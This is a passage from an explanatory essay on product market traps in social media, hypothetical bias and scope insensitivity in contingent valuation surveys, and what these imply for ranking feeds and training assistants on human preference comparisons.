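It can also turn non-users into users. Call what someone gets from using a platform when everyone else does *U*, and what they get from staying off it when everyone else is on it *N*. Both are relative to a world where nobody uses it, which counts as zero. Then:

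value of having an account = U − N

value of the platform's existence = U

Suppose *N* is −50 and *U* is −10. An account is then worth 40 to this person, who will willingly keep it even though they would be better off if the platform had never existed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

A user can be in a trap even if they know the alternatives, understand the product, choose deliberately and bear all the consequences, so that all four premises behind the inference from behaviour hold. Their choice shows that they prefer using the platform to being the only one off it, but it can't show that they benefit from the platform, because no individual can choose a world without it. This affects retention as much as clicks, since someone in a trap has a good reason to come back every day.

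A company can also raise the value of an account by making *N* worse. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) cites TikTok hiding comments and X blocking full threads for people without accounts. It adds that notifications may steer users towards whatever they would most fear missing. A ranking system trained on return visits could learn to do this without anyone intending it, and the company's figures would improve.

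### Paying for everyone to leave

In 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues tested for traps among American college students recruited through the company College Pulse. The TikTok experiment ended with 371 users and 336 non-users, and the Instagram experiment with 235 users and 25 non-users. Another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps.

Students first practised on a ride-sharing app. The researchers then asked users what payment they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Each student chose repeatedly between money and the account until their answers placed their price within a $20 range. A computer would draw an offer, and a student selected for the study would get that offer if it was above their price. Overstating their price therefore couldn't raise the payment, but it could make the student miss an offer they would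 have liked.

Next, students imagined that the researchers had recruited two-thirds of their university. They named a new price for leaving, knowing that all the other participants had also received an offer to leave.

Finally, they chose for the whole group. One student, drawn at random, would decide whether all participants, including the decider, left or all stayed. The students first chose without any payment to the decider. Those who wanted everyone to leave were then offered money to have everyone stay, so "paying" meant turning money down. Those who wanted everyone to stay were offered money to have everyone leave. The researchers promised to pay the other participants just enough to make up for their loss, so that deciders wouldn't need to worry about them. A decider who went back to the app early would end the break for everyone and get nothing.

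| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users need once others have offers to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for users to leave | $65 | $39 |
| Share of non-users who would pay for users to leave | 83% | 56% |

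In the formulas above, *U* is −$24 and *U* − *N* is $55 for the average TikTok user, so *N* is −$79. Being the only one off TikTok for four weeks would cost the average user $79 compared with nobody having it. Students who were already off it put their own loss a little lower, at $65, which makes sense because people who mind being left out are more likely to join. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$53 for users, compared with −$39 for the few non-users.

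The evidence for a trap is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median Instagram user would have needed about $10 to accept everyone leaving, so a minority with strong feelings pulls the average below zero. But when asked hypothetically, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 57% of Instagram users said so of Instagram, which is the opposite order from the dollar valuations. The valuations concerned a month without the app on campus rather than a world without it, but the reversal is still a reason not to rely on either percentage.

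No university came close enough for the mass deactivation to go ahead. Bursztyn and colleagues' wording had suggested it was likely, which they concede may come close to deception. Instagram participants put the chance at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less negative about the platform. Even so, any one student had only a tiny chance of deciding for everybody, so the amounts students stated for collective departure are closer to survey answers than the word "experiment" suggests.

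The sample may also have exaggerated the discontent. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the Instagram users who refused were less likely than those who agreed to prefer a world without it (39% did). About two-thirds of participants were women, and all were between 18 and 30. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the idea.

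Students also valued map apps less when everyone would lose them than when only they would, which suggests that some of the drop reflects a general dislike of phones or big technology companies. But the collective value of maps stayed well above zero, and the drop was larger for Instagram, so the wording of the question alone doesn't seem to make people want to abolish things.

The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without their platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, at 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Another 33% of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, so the self-control problem and the trap probably coexist. Yet about a third of each group said they wouldn't mind being the only one to leave.

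A later experiment supports the more general point that one person's choice is a poor guide to a collective one. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps much more when a ban would remove everyone from TikTok than when only they would leave it.

These experiments cover social apps, and it's an open question whether assistants also create traps. Job applications may be one. Each applicant gains by having an assistant polish the cover letter, but once everyone does so, employers learn very little from the letters. Every applicant would still have to use an assistant, so its usage figures would be high.

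### What creators learn to make

Ranking also affects users by changing what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranked feeds reward some messages, so posters learn which ones spread, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. Suppose the writer of the bicycle repair guide notices that a rant about cycle lanes gets ten times as many readers, and starts writing rants. A year later, someone who liked the guides finds few of them and clicks on rants instead, which looks in the data like a growing taste for rants.

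No single click shows the change, because users can only choose among posts that already exist. Ordinary product tests will mostly miss it too. If a platform gives 1% of users a feed that favours repair guides, the author gains hardly any readers and has no reason to write differently, so both groups of users still get posts from the same supply.

Clementson uses this to make sense of conflicting research on persuasion. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment on X found that its algorithmic feed shifted some opinions. Both studies compared readers, so a null result is compatible with either a large effect on what people write or none. Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure how large the effect is. Constantin relies on the same mechanism in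 replying to Mosseri that professional accounts post so much because ranking rewarded them for it.

### What a question about one post leaves out

Economists dealt with Krutilla's problem by asking people, and companies could do the same, but their usual questions are too narrow. The uncle can truthfully answer that a political quarrel was worth his time, and the hotel owner can truthfully prefer the more convincing of two fake reviews. A company that replaced clicks with surveys about individual items might correct for impulsive viewing and still learn nothing about either person's wider concerns, or about whether users wish the platform didn't exist.

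Paid comparisons of assistants' answers are a partial exception, because the developer can instruct workers to mark down a reply that would hurt somebody else, but the developer has then already decided which harms count. Workers also see one reply at a time, and a single fake review does little damage compared with a million.

A question closer to the Alaska survey would describe a change to the whole system and what the respondent would give up for it. For example, a platform could ask whether people would want everyone's feed to contain fewer rants if their own became a little less entertaining. The platform would also have to ask people outside the app, because a pop-up in a feed reaches only people who are already scrolling.

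## Hypothetical bias: answers that cost nothing

If a platform asked people whether they would accept a slightly less entertaining feed so that everyone saw fewer rants, many would probably say yes, because their answer wouldn't change their own feed. They might feel differently once their feed got duller. Economists call this hypothetical bias, the difference between the value people state when nothing is at stake and the value they show when they must pay. They usually express it as a ratio. If one group says it would pay $20 on average for something, and a similar group actually pays $10 on average, the ratio is 2.

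That ratio can include the effects of two other problems, strategic answering and social desirability. A strategic respondent believes the answer will affect what happens and adjusts it to get a better result. Social desirability affects answers when respondents want to look good, to the interviewer or to themselves. Hypothetical bias can occur without either motive, since someone can say $20 because they haven't thought about what else they would do with the money.

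The causes matter because they call for different remedies. Convincing people that their answers count should make careless respondents more careful, but it gives strategic ones more reason to distort their answers. Real payment doesn't remove the wish to look good either. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a review by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter in which people overstated what they would pay towards a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The experimenters suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and warned that even real donations in an experiment may be too high for the same reason.

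### When people have to pay

In a typical test, researchers ask one group what it would pay for something and sell the same thing to another group for real money. The results depend a lot on what is for sale. In a series of studies, Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein found that people consistently said they would pay more for hunting permits than people actually paid. But when other researchers offered people pints of strawberries, the stated and real values agreed.

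In 2005, Murphy, Allen and colleagues combined the results of such tests in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. They found 59 studies that reported both kinds of value, and kept the 28 that measured WTP in money and used the same method for the stated and the real amounts. Across the 83 comparisons in these studies, the median ratio of stated to real value was 1.35, so in half of them people overstated by 35% or less. A few very high ratios, the largest 25.08, raised the mean to 2.60. The lowest ratio was 0.76, meaning that people paid more than others had said they would.

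Other reviews also find overstatement, but by different amounts. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, estimates that the overstatement is about twofold. Across the reviews that Haghani and colleagues collected, the estimates range from a factor of 1.2 to 3.13.

Even the best-known findings about what makes the bias larger can rest on little evidence. An earlier meta-analysis by John List and Craig Gallet reported more bias when researchers asked about willingness to accept than about willingness to pay, and more for public goods than for private ones. Murphy and colleagues rechecked the data and found that the first result depended on two extreme values from a single study, which had also used different methods to measure the stated and real amounts. The result about public goods held up, but in their own data it appeared in some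 models and not others. Their data also showed more bias among students, but all the student studies took place in laboratories, so either the students or the setting could explain the difference.

The clearest pattern they found was that the bias grew with the amount people stated. Their simplest model predicts a ratio of 1.84 at a stated value of $7.18 and 2.59 at $26.55. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because a study that happens to collect unusually high answers will have both a high stated value and a high ratio.

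There is no generally accepted theory of why the bias occurs. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) argues that standard theory gives no useful guidance because the bias lies outside it, and reports much better predictions after adding task familiarity and contextual cues, two factors drawn from research on how people actually choose. The role of familiarity fits the strawberry example, since most people have bought strawberries but few have ever bid for a hunting permit. By the same logic, people should be quite good at saying whether they want another cooking video and worse at saying whether they want a feed with more "civic value".

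Dividing the Alaska survey's $2.8 billion by the median ratio gives about $2.1 billion, and dividing it by the mean ratio gives about $1.1 billion. But the ratios come from studies in which one group knew that nothing was at stake, so they apply to the Alaska survey only if its respondents believed the same.

### Samuelson's opposite prediction

Samuelson feared that people would understate how much they care. He wrote in 1954 that each person has a selfish interest in doing so, in the hope that others will cover the cost.

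Suppose ten neighbours would each get $50 of value from a street light that costs $300. The city will install it if their stated values add up to at least $300, and will bill each of them for the amount they state. If nine neighbours say $50 and the tenth says $5, the total is $455, so the tenth gets the light and saves $45. But if all ten say $5 for the same reason, the total is only $50 and the city doesn't install the light.

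The incentive reverses if the survey doesn't determine what anyone pays. A charity might ask whether people would donate to a new nature reserve to decide whether to run a campaign. Carson argues that a person who wants the reserve should say yes, so the campaign goes ahead, and then leave the donating to others. Surveys about new products overpredict sales for a similar reason. A yes makes the product more likely to reach the shops, and the respondent can decide later whether to buy it. With products already on sale, people tend to understate their interest, perhaps hoping for a lower price.

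Some of what researchers record as hypothetical bias may be strategic answering. Actual donations are also a poor measure of what a public good is worth to people, because they may be too low while the survey answers are too high. Samuelson's explanation for the low donations is that people can benefit from a public good without paying for it.

### Why a vote can be an honest answer

Carson and the economist Theodore Groves argued that the right question can remove the incentive to misreport in either direction. The question must be consequential, meaning that respondents believe their answers may affect what happens and what they pay. They considered a yes-or-no vote on a plan with a fixed cost.

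Call the plan's value to the respondent *v* and its cost to them *t*. Suppose that voting yes rather than no raises the chance that the plan goes ahead by a small amount *d*. Then:

expected gain from voting yes = d × (v − t)

If the plan costs $60, voting yes brings an expected gain to someone who values it at $80 and an expected loss to someone who values it at $40. This holds for any *d* above zero, so even a person with a tiny influence does best by voting yes only when the plan is worth its price to them. If *d* is exactly zero, their answer has no effect, and the theory doesn't predict what it will be.

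Carson lists two further conditions. First, the government must be able to make everyone pay if the plan goes ahead, however they voted, because otherwise people could vote yes and avoid the bill. Second, the offer must be a single take-it-or-leave-it choice that doesn't affect later offers, because someone who expects a better price after voting no has a reason to refuse a plan they want. By this second standard, the first vote in the Alaska survey is better evidence than the second vote, because the second price showed respondents that the cost could change.

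The US Department of the Interior's *Natural Resource Damage Assessments* (1994), a notice of proposed rules, favoured voting questions for similar reasons. It added that Americans already vote on taxes for schools and roads but hardly ever have to name the most they would pay for something.

Consequentiality gives people a reason to be honest, but a very weak one. Suppose that saying yes also gives a person some pleasure, or spares them some embarrassment, worth *w*. They will then say yes whenever *d* × (*v* − *t*) + *w* is above zero. If the plan is worth $20 less than its price and the vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the matter, the expected loss from a yes is two thousandths of a cent, which almost any pleasure or relief would outweigh. The incentive is just as weak in a real referendum, though, and Carson claims only that a good survey has the same incentives as a binding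 vote.

The evidence for the argument is fairly good. Christian Vossler and colleagues tested it in field experiments in 2012 and concluded that hypothetical choices can reveal people's true preferences for public goods, provided people think their decisions have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. However, researchers can tell people that their answers count but can't make everyone believe it, and those who do believe it may differ from the rest in other ways.

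A few American surveys have also used almost the same wording as a real ballot measure. According to Carson, the survey results came close to the actual votes, and were somewhat lower when researchers counted "don't know" as a no. For goods that people use, surveys also gave slightly lower values on average than market behaviour did. Carson has spent decades doing this kind of survey for governments, so he isn't neutral, but anyone can check the ballot results.

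He objects mainly that researchers in the laboratory studies repeatedly tell one group that its answers are purely hypothetical, while the designers of a good survey try to persuade people of the opposite. Little (2012) notes that, on this view, data can't simply be divided into hypothetical and actual. That seems right, and it makes a single correction factor for all surveys hard to defend.

### Scripts, certainty and a discount

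Researchers have tried to reduce the bias by changing the survey or by correcting the answers afterwards.

The best-known change is a cheap-talk script, a short passage before the question that warns that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay and asks people not to do so. Other surveys remind people of their budget, have them swear an oath to answer honestly, give them time to think, or tell them that officials will use the results.

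Researchers usually correct for hypothetical bias by asking a follow-up question about certainty. When someone says yes, the interviewer asks how sure they are on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researcher counts unsure answers as no. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say yes, 45 of them with a certainty of at least 7 and 30 with a certainty of at least 9. Support for the plan is then 60% without a correction, 45% with a cut-off of 7, and 30% with a cut-off of 9.

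In *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018), Penn and Hu analysed 131 studies and found that cheap talk, consequentiality and certainty follow-ups each reduced the bias significantly. In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), they found that cheap talk worked better for public goods, when combined with other remedies, and when the initial bias was larger. They suggest that some studies found no effect because there was little bias to remove. Haghani and colleagues also conclude, in the second part of their review, that the remedies work overall, with some variation.

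Many of these tests have no real payments to compare with, so they can show that a script lowered the stated values but not that it made them correct. A warning that people overstate what they would pay could lead an honest respondent to give too low a figure.

Certainty scales have a related problem. Loomis (2014) reports that researchers can use them to lower stated values until they match actual cash contributions. This is useful if contributions are the right target, but it overcorrects if Carson is right that people hold back on donations because they expect others to give. Researchers also have no way to choose the cut-off for goods that nobody can pay for separately, where surveys are most needed.

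In January 1994 NOAA, the agency that had appointed the Arrow and Solow panel, proposed standards that included a blunter solution called calibration, which adjusts survey values towards what people would really pay. Murphy and colleagues give its calibration factor as two, which would have reduced the Alaska figure to $1.4 billion. A factor of two is close to the average overstatement in some reviews, but it is a poor fit for studies whose ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08.

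NOAA issued a new version of the proposal in August 1995, after a series of public meetings, and a final rule in January 1996 (NOAA, 1996). In a law review article, *NOAA's Latest Attempt at Natural Resource Damages Regulation*, Copple (1995) complained that the new version avoided the most controversial issues, including how to value the losses.

### Documentaries and comedies

A court setting damages needs an amount, so if people overstate a value by a factor of two, the damages double. Companies mostly need to rank the items in a feed, so they should be less vulnerable to hypothetical bias than courts, but only if people overstate everything equally. This application to feeds is an inference, and the factor of two is invented.

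Suppose we somehow knew what four films were really worth to a viewer, in cents. The viewer's stated values could be wrong in two ways:

| Film | Real value | Stated value if the viewer doubles everything | Stated value if the viewer doubles documentaries and adds 20% to comedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy 1 | 40 | 80 | 48 |
| Documentary 1 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Comedy 2 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Documentary 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

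Doubling every number leaves the order unchanged. In the last column, both documentaries move up a place, so the viewer gets a documentary first when they would rather have a comedy. A discount like NOAA's wouldn't help, because halving every number in that column would leave the wrong order in place. The company would need a separate correction for each type of film.

Some evidence suggests the uneven kind of error. People overstated their support for wildlife but not for a voucher, and Haghani and colleagues describe another experiment that found significantly more bias for planting trees in public places than for a private good. If the wish to seem like a good person explains this, it should also inflate the stated value of documentaries, serious news and anything else people feel they ought to like.

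More reassuring evidence comes from choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several features, such as price and travel time. Many of those that Haghani and colleagues reviewed found that people overstated how much they would pay in total, or how often they would buy anything, but not how much of one feature they would give up for another. This suggests asking "Which of these would you rather watch?" instead of "Would you watch this?"

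Even if people overstate their answers by the same factor for every item, the ranking can still be wrong when a company adds survey answers to clicks. In the earlier example, the bicycle repair guide scored 1.45 and the political quarrel 1.30 when the survey had a weight of 2. If people say "worth my time" twice as often as they mean it, the true chances are 0.30 for the guide and 0.15 for the quarrel. The scores would then be 0.85 and 1.00, so the quarrel should have come first. A company that sets its weights by judgment won't correct for this, but one that sets them by experiment may do so without noticing, because it will settle on a lower weight for inflated answers.

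If people overrate all of an assistant's replies equally, comparisons between them are unaffected, because only the differences between reward scores count. But if people overrate one sort of reply, for example because they feel they should prefer the more scholarly one, the reward model will learn to overrate it too.

### What people say and what they click

Several studies have compared what users say with what they do, but none had a benchmark as clear as a cash payment.

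Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies*, asked whether people can rate things they haven't tried. In their first study, 21 people rated five recommended songs on a five-point scale after seeing only the title, artist and album cover. They then listened to each song for at least 30 seconds and rated it again. The average rating rose by 0.59 points. Another 19 people rated the songs only after listening. Their ratings were slightly higher than the first group's initial ratings, but the difference could have been due to chance.

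The second study used short films with newspaper descriptions, and average ratings were almost identical before and after viewing. So people didn't overstate in either study. Judging by the song results, they seem to guess cautiously when they know little. That is a different problem from hypothetical bias and is easier to fix, by giving them more information.

The film result also shows how averages can mislead. When participants could choose a film again after watching all three, 62% picked a different one. Some may have wanted to avoid seeing the same film twice, but an unchanged average still shouldn't give much reassurance to a company that cares about the order of recommendations.

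Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided 10 coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but didn't engage more with the reliable sources.

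The coins usefully prevent participants from overstating the value of all content equally, since nobody can give extra coins to everything. The only remaining error is favouring some types of content over others. However, the coins have no value outside the exercise, and young people may want researchers to see them choosing trustworthy news. To address this risk, Kim and colleagues used follow-up interviews in which participants arranged a feed for an invented person instead of themselves. The participants again put reliable sources near the top, and their feeds were less similar to an engagement-ranked feed than random feeds were. But people may choose different content for somebody else than they want to read themselves.

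The final sample had only 20 people, and the researchers collected the data in late 2024. They excluded the four people who showed no gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality post after giving that type one coin or none. But a person who spread 10 coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give most of them just one.

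In the largest comparison, *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a working news app had listed in their profiles with the articles they opened between January and June 2026. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. The figure expected by chance was 62%, which Park estimated by giving users each other's profiles at random. It was that high because so many people list and read the same popular categories.

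Park also compared each user's whole list of interests with the three categories they clicked most. On average, 23% of the categories on either list were on both, compared with 16% for shuffled profiles. The measure understates the agreement, because someone who lists six interests and reads only those can't score above 50%. Many users had also clicked very little, and the average was 30% among those with at least five clicks.

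What people say is therefore informative but incomplete, as Park concludes. Their clicks can differ from their stated interests even if they report those interests accurately. About 65% of the clicks came from headline sections, where users respond to what the app shows them. When users went to a category page instead, the categories they clicked most had more weight in their profiles. Stated interests may match behaviour better when people are looking for something than when they are reacting to what they see.

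None of these studies measures hypothetical bias as economists define it. Doing so would require treating clicks as the truth, as economists treat payments, but a click can reflect impulse or a prominent headline. A company that corrected survey answers until they matched clicks would be paying for surveys only to predict clicks.

A better test would make the statement binding. Suppose a service asks viewers in the afternoon what they want to watch that evening and then plays it, with a short delay before they can switch. If people who say they want documentaries stop choosing them once the choice is binding, they were overstating their interest. If they still choose documentaries in the afternoon but watch comedies when they can pick from the whole catalogue at night, their answers were honest and the difference comes from weak self-control. The participants who set binding time limits on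 their own apps behaved like this second group.

### Answers that change what people get

Some questions that companies ask users are already consequential. A user who tells a feed to show more documentaries will get more of them and have less time for comedies, so someone who exaggerates their interest in documentaries may lose time for comedies they would rather watch. This gives users a much stronger incentive to answer truthfully than a vote on an oil-spill plan does, because each user's own answer has a large effect on the result.

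The user has to believe this, though. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study was confident that they alone controlled the feed, while another thought the platform pushed popular posts regardless. The second participant has little reason to fill in a preference form carefully. In Park's news app, only 11% of the clicks that could be checked were on articles in that day's recommendation list, so users could reasonably have concluded that their profile settings didn't matter much.

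Giving feedback too much influence also causes problems. Another participant in the study by Kim and colleagues liked one conspiracy post and was then shown many similar ones. People who expect an overreaction may hide a mild interest, or exaggerate a dislike to make sure the system registers it. They are then answering strategically, as Samuelson feared, even though they aren't sharing a cost with anyone.

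A pop-up asking whether a post was worth the user's time falls between a hypothetical question and one with real consequences. The user has already spent the time, so the answer matters to them only if it changes future recommendations. A company could state next to the question that it does, much as researchers tell respondents that officials will read the results. It could show this message to a random half of users to see whether their answers change. The message would have to be true, or users would soon learn to ignore it.

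A paid worker's choice between two replies from an assistant may well affect how the assistant behaves, but the *v* − *t* in the formula for the vote belongs to somebody else. The developer can check the worker's choices and pay for accuracy, but that rewards agreement with the instructions or with other workers rather than a truthful report of what the worker would want. A worker who lazily prefers the longer or more confident reply faces no penalty unless a check catches it.

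## Embedding: answers that ignore quantity

People can answer a survey honestly, believe that their answers count, and still ignore how much a plan would achieve. If a household would pay $30 to save 2,000 birds and the same amount to save 200,000, it is hard to say what the $30 measures. Economists call this problem embedding, meaning that the stated value of a good barely changes when the good gets larger or becomes part of a bigger package.

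Researchers have used the word for several findings:

- Insensitivity to scope means that people give about the same value for different amounts of the same good.
- A part-whole effect means that people value a package about as highly as one of the things in it.
- An order effect means that the value of a good depends on what people were asked about before it.

Carson and Czajkowski report advice to drop the word "embedding" because of this ambiguity in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*. The distinction matters because standard economic theory predicts order effects, while the other two are harder to defend.

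The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported an early example in 1986. According to Arrow and colleagues, people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one region. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published a stronger example in 1992, which the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes in a passage quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias. Some people said what they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and others said what they would pay for better rescue equipment and personnel, which are only part of preparedness. The two amounts were about the same.

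Two suspected explanations for answers that ignore quantity were that people have a sum in mind for good causes in general and name it whatever the question, and that they are paying for the warm glow of giving. Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*. The results generally didn't fit either explanation but instead supported one based on prominence, roughly the idea that the feature people find most important dominates their answer. For example, someone who cares mainly that birds are dying may give little weight to how many.

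### Chicago and the Grand Canyon

Carson and Czajkowski illustrate order effects with a simplified example from early research on air pollution. One group of people in Chicago put a value on cleaner air at home and then on cleaner air at the Grand Canyon. Another group valued them in the reverse order.

| | Chicago first | Grand Canyon first |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air in Chicago | $100 | $70 |
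| Cleaner air at the Grand Canyon | $30 | $60 |
| Both | $130 | $130 |

The totals agree, but the Grand Canyon is worth twice as much when it comes first. That would worry a policymaker who wants a single true value, but it needn't mean anyone answered badly. People who have already paid for one improvement have less money left and may feel less need for another. Carson and Czajkowski use British data to show that the effect can be very large even for ordinary goods such as food and clothing when people can't choose the quantities themselves.

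Order effects still matter when someone adds up the answers. A household might truthfully be willing to pay $50 to prevent one oil spill, but Arrow and colleagues point out that it would hardly pay $50, or even $5, to prevent each kind of environmental damage one can think of. An agency that values each project as if it were the only one, and then carries out all of them, will overstate the total benefit.

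### 2,000 birds or 200,000

The most famous evidence of insensitivity to scope comes from an Exxon-funded study by William Desvousges and colleagues. Shoppers in Atlanta filled in a questionnaire about putting wire nets over ponds of waste oil, where migrating birds land and die. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

| Birds saved | Share of the population, as the questionnaire put it | Average willingness to pay |
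|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1%" | $80 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1%" | $78 |
| 200,000 | "about 2%" | $88 |

The median was $25 in all three groups. Arrow and colleagues accepted that each extra bird might be worth less than the one before, but they found it hard to see how a consistent person could value the first 2,000 birds so highly and the next 198,000 at nothing.

The middle column suggests that people who were thinking about the health of the population, rather than individual birds, read three descriptions of a small loss. Carson argues that many professional ecologists would have responded the same way. He also reports that Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a shopping mall, telling one group that 1% of the birds were at risk and another that 10% were. The second group was willing to pay substantially more.

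Hanemann's result shows that shoppers do respond to a large enough difference, but he tested a much bigger share of the population than the original study had. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation: the wrong tool to measure passive-use losses*, had already given the best reply to the defence. They agreed that people have difficulty valuing such small changes in a population, but pointed out that most damage cases concern small, temporary changes. This reply also applies to the Alaska survey, which told respondents that no bird species faced extinction. Desvousges and colleagues also reported a second failure, which misleading percentages could not explain. People would pay no more for a network of centres equipped to handle all oil spills than for local centres that could handle only small ones.

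The bird study was also imprecise. Each group had fewer than 300 people, and their answers varied widely. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of $21 to a rise of $37 for the change in stated value between the smallest and largest plans. The study therefore rules out stated values growing anywhere near as fast as the number of birds, but not a rise of a third.

### Surveys that passed

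The NOAA panel wanted surveys used in lawsuits to pass a consistency check called a scope test, in which separate groups value a smaller and a larger amount of the good. The Alaska survey had not included one.

*Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) describes a survey that did. It concerned DDT and other chemicals on the seabed off Los Angeles that were making it harder for local wildlife to reproduce. Interviewers told 1,857 Californians that two bird species and two fish species would recover naturally in 50 years. They told another 953 people only about the two fish species, and said these would recover naturally in 15 years. In both versions a clean-up would cut the wait to five years, and neither group knew about the other version. Each person voted for or against the clean-up at one randomly chosen tax amount.

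| One-off tax | Yes votes, birds and fish | Yes votes, fish only |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 56% | 36% |
| $25 | 46% | 25% |
| $80 | 33% | 18% |
| $140 | 26% | 15% |
| $215 | 22% | 11% |

The lower-bound averages were $63.24 and $34.02. Respondents to a survey in Australia about preserving the Kakadu Conservation Zone similarly valued the larger good at almost twice as much as the smaller one.

These results refute the claim that survey answers always ignore scope. They show less about the effect of quantity alone, because the DDT survey changed several things at once. The larger plan covered four species instead of two, included bald eagles and peregrine falcons, and sped recovery up by 45 years instead of 10. Multiplying species by years makes the larger plan nine times as big, but respondents valued it at less than twice as much. That may be sensible, since people might care most about whether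 the animals recover at all, but the scope test can't settle this because it checks only whether the value rises.

It is also unclear how often surveys pass scope tests. Carson reviewed the research in 1997 and found 30 split-sample tests in which people responded to scope. But Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train reviewed it in 2012 and counted only a little more than a third of studies as passes. In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024) objects that they classed a study as "mixed" if it reported both significant and insignificant effects, which penalised researchers for showing that a result depended on the statistical model. He adds that one of his own papers counted as a pass only after a referee called such checks "nonsense" and the editor had him publish a single version. His complaint is fair, but his example also suggests that some published passes are less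 solid than they look.

A failed scope test has several possible explanations. Carson and Czajkowski find that people often fail the test when the good is a reduction in a very small risk. People also handle such risks badly when buying insurance. If a plan protects land to save one endangered species, people may reasonably assume that it protects everything else living there, so adding more species to the description changes little. They may also doubt that the government can deliver the larger plan. Sometimes more of a good isn't better. Carson suggests that people might welcome a few more wolves but not a lot more.

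### The adding-up test

Critics of contingent valuation have proposed a stricter test, which asks whether the value rises by the right amount. For two goods A and B:

value of A and B together = value of A + value of B once A is in place and paid for

Suppose A is cleaning a river and B is cleaning a lake. All the numbers are invented.

| What each group values | Answer |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the river | $40 |
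| Cleaning the lake, when the river is already clean and the household has paid $40 for it | $25 |
| Cleaning both | $65 if the answers add up |

A household that pays its full $40 for the river is as well off as before. If it then pays its full $25 for the lake, it is still as well off, and it has spent $65. So $65 must be the most it would pay for both. If the third group says $45, the survey passes the scope test, because $45 is more than $40, but it fails the adding-up test, because the lake added only $5 instead of $25.

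The second group has to value the lake with the river already paid for. A group that values the lake alone might say $35, and the total of $75 would be too high for the same reason that people value the Grand Canyon less when it comes after Chicago.

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, ran this kind of test on a package of improvements in water quality. They valued each part as an addition to the others and followed the procedures that Carson and Groves recommend for getting truthful answers. They called theirs the first adding-up test to do both. The values of the parts still didn't add up to the value of the whole package, and poor incentives are a less convincing explanation for this failure than they would be for failures in older studies.

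Poor data is a better excuse. Whitehead's *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates in "An adding up test"* found that support didn't fall steadily as the price rose, so the estimates depended heavily on the statistical method. With two of three other methods, willingness to pay for the whole did not differ significantly from the sum for the parts. Whitehead later admitted that he had been wrong to check only whether two confidence intervals overlapped, since estimates with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly. In his corrected analysis, the sum falls inside the interval for the whole, but he describes that interval as very wide. Estimates this imprecise can't show that the answers add up. They mostly show that the survey was a poor basis for the test, and it would be for setting damages too.

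The argument had become bitter again after the Deepwater Horizon spill. According to Whitehead, BP paid Desvousges, Mathews and Train to discredit contingent valuation, while he himself worked for the State of Florida. The dispute extended to estimates based on behaviour. Whitehead and three colleagues had put the spill's cost to recreational fishing at $585 million. After Train challenged the figure, they published a correction with a best estimate of $78 million.

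Even a clear failure of the adding-up test wouldn't show what had gone wrong, because people also fail it with things they buy all the time. When Ian Bateman and colleagues tried it on students with pizza and coffee, the students' values didn't add up either. Carson compares this to car dealers, who routinely sell extras to customers who decide to buy them only after buying the car. He also notes that people taking the test have to imagine they have received and paid for something.

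The pizza and coffee result makes the adding-up test a weak argument for preferring behaviour to surveys. But it doesn't justify valuing parts separately and adding them up. If people's values for the parts don't add up to their value for the whole even with pizza, it is safer to ask about the whole directly.

### Forty good posts and a wasted evening

Feeds depend on this kind of addition. A ranking system scores posts one at a time, and users answer item-level surveys about one post at a time. A company that adds up the answers to judge its feed assumes that the value of the whole feed equals the sum of the values of its posts. No published finding cited here tests that assumption directly, so applying this research to feeds is an inference.

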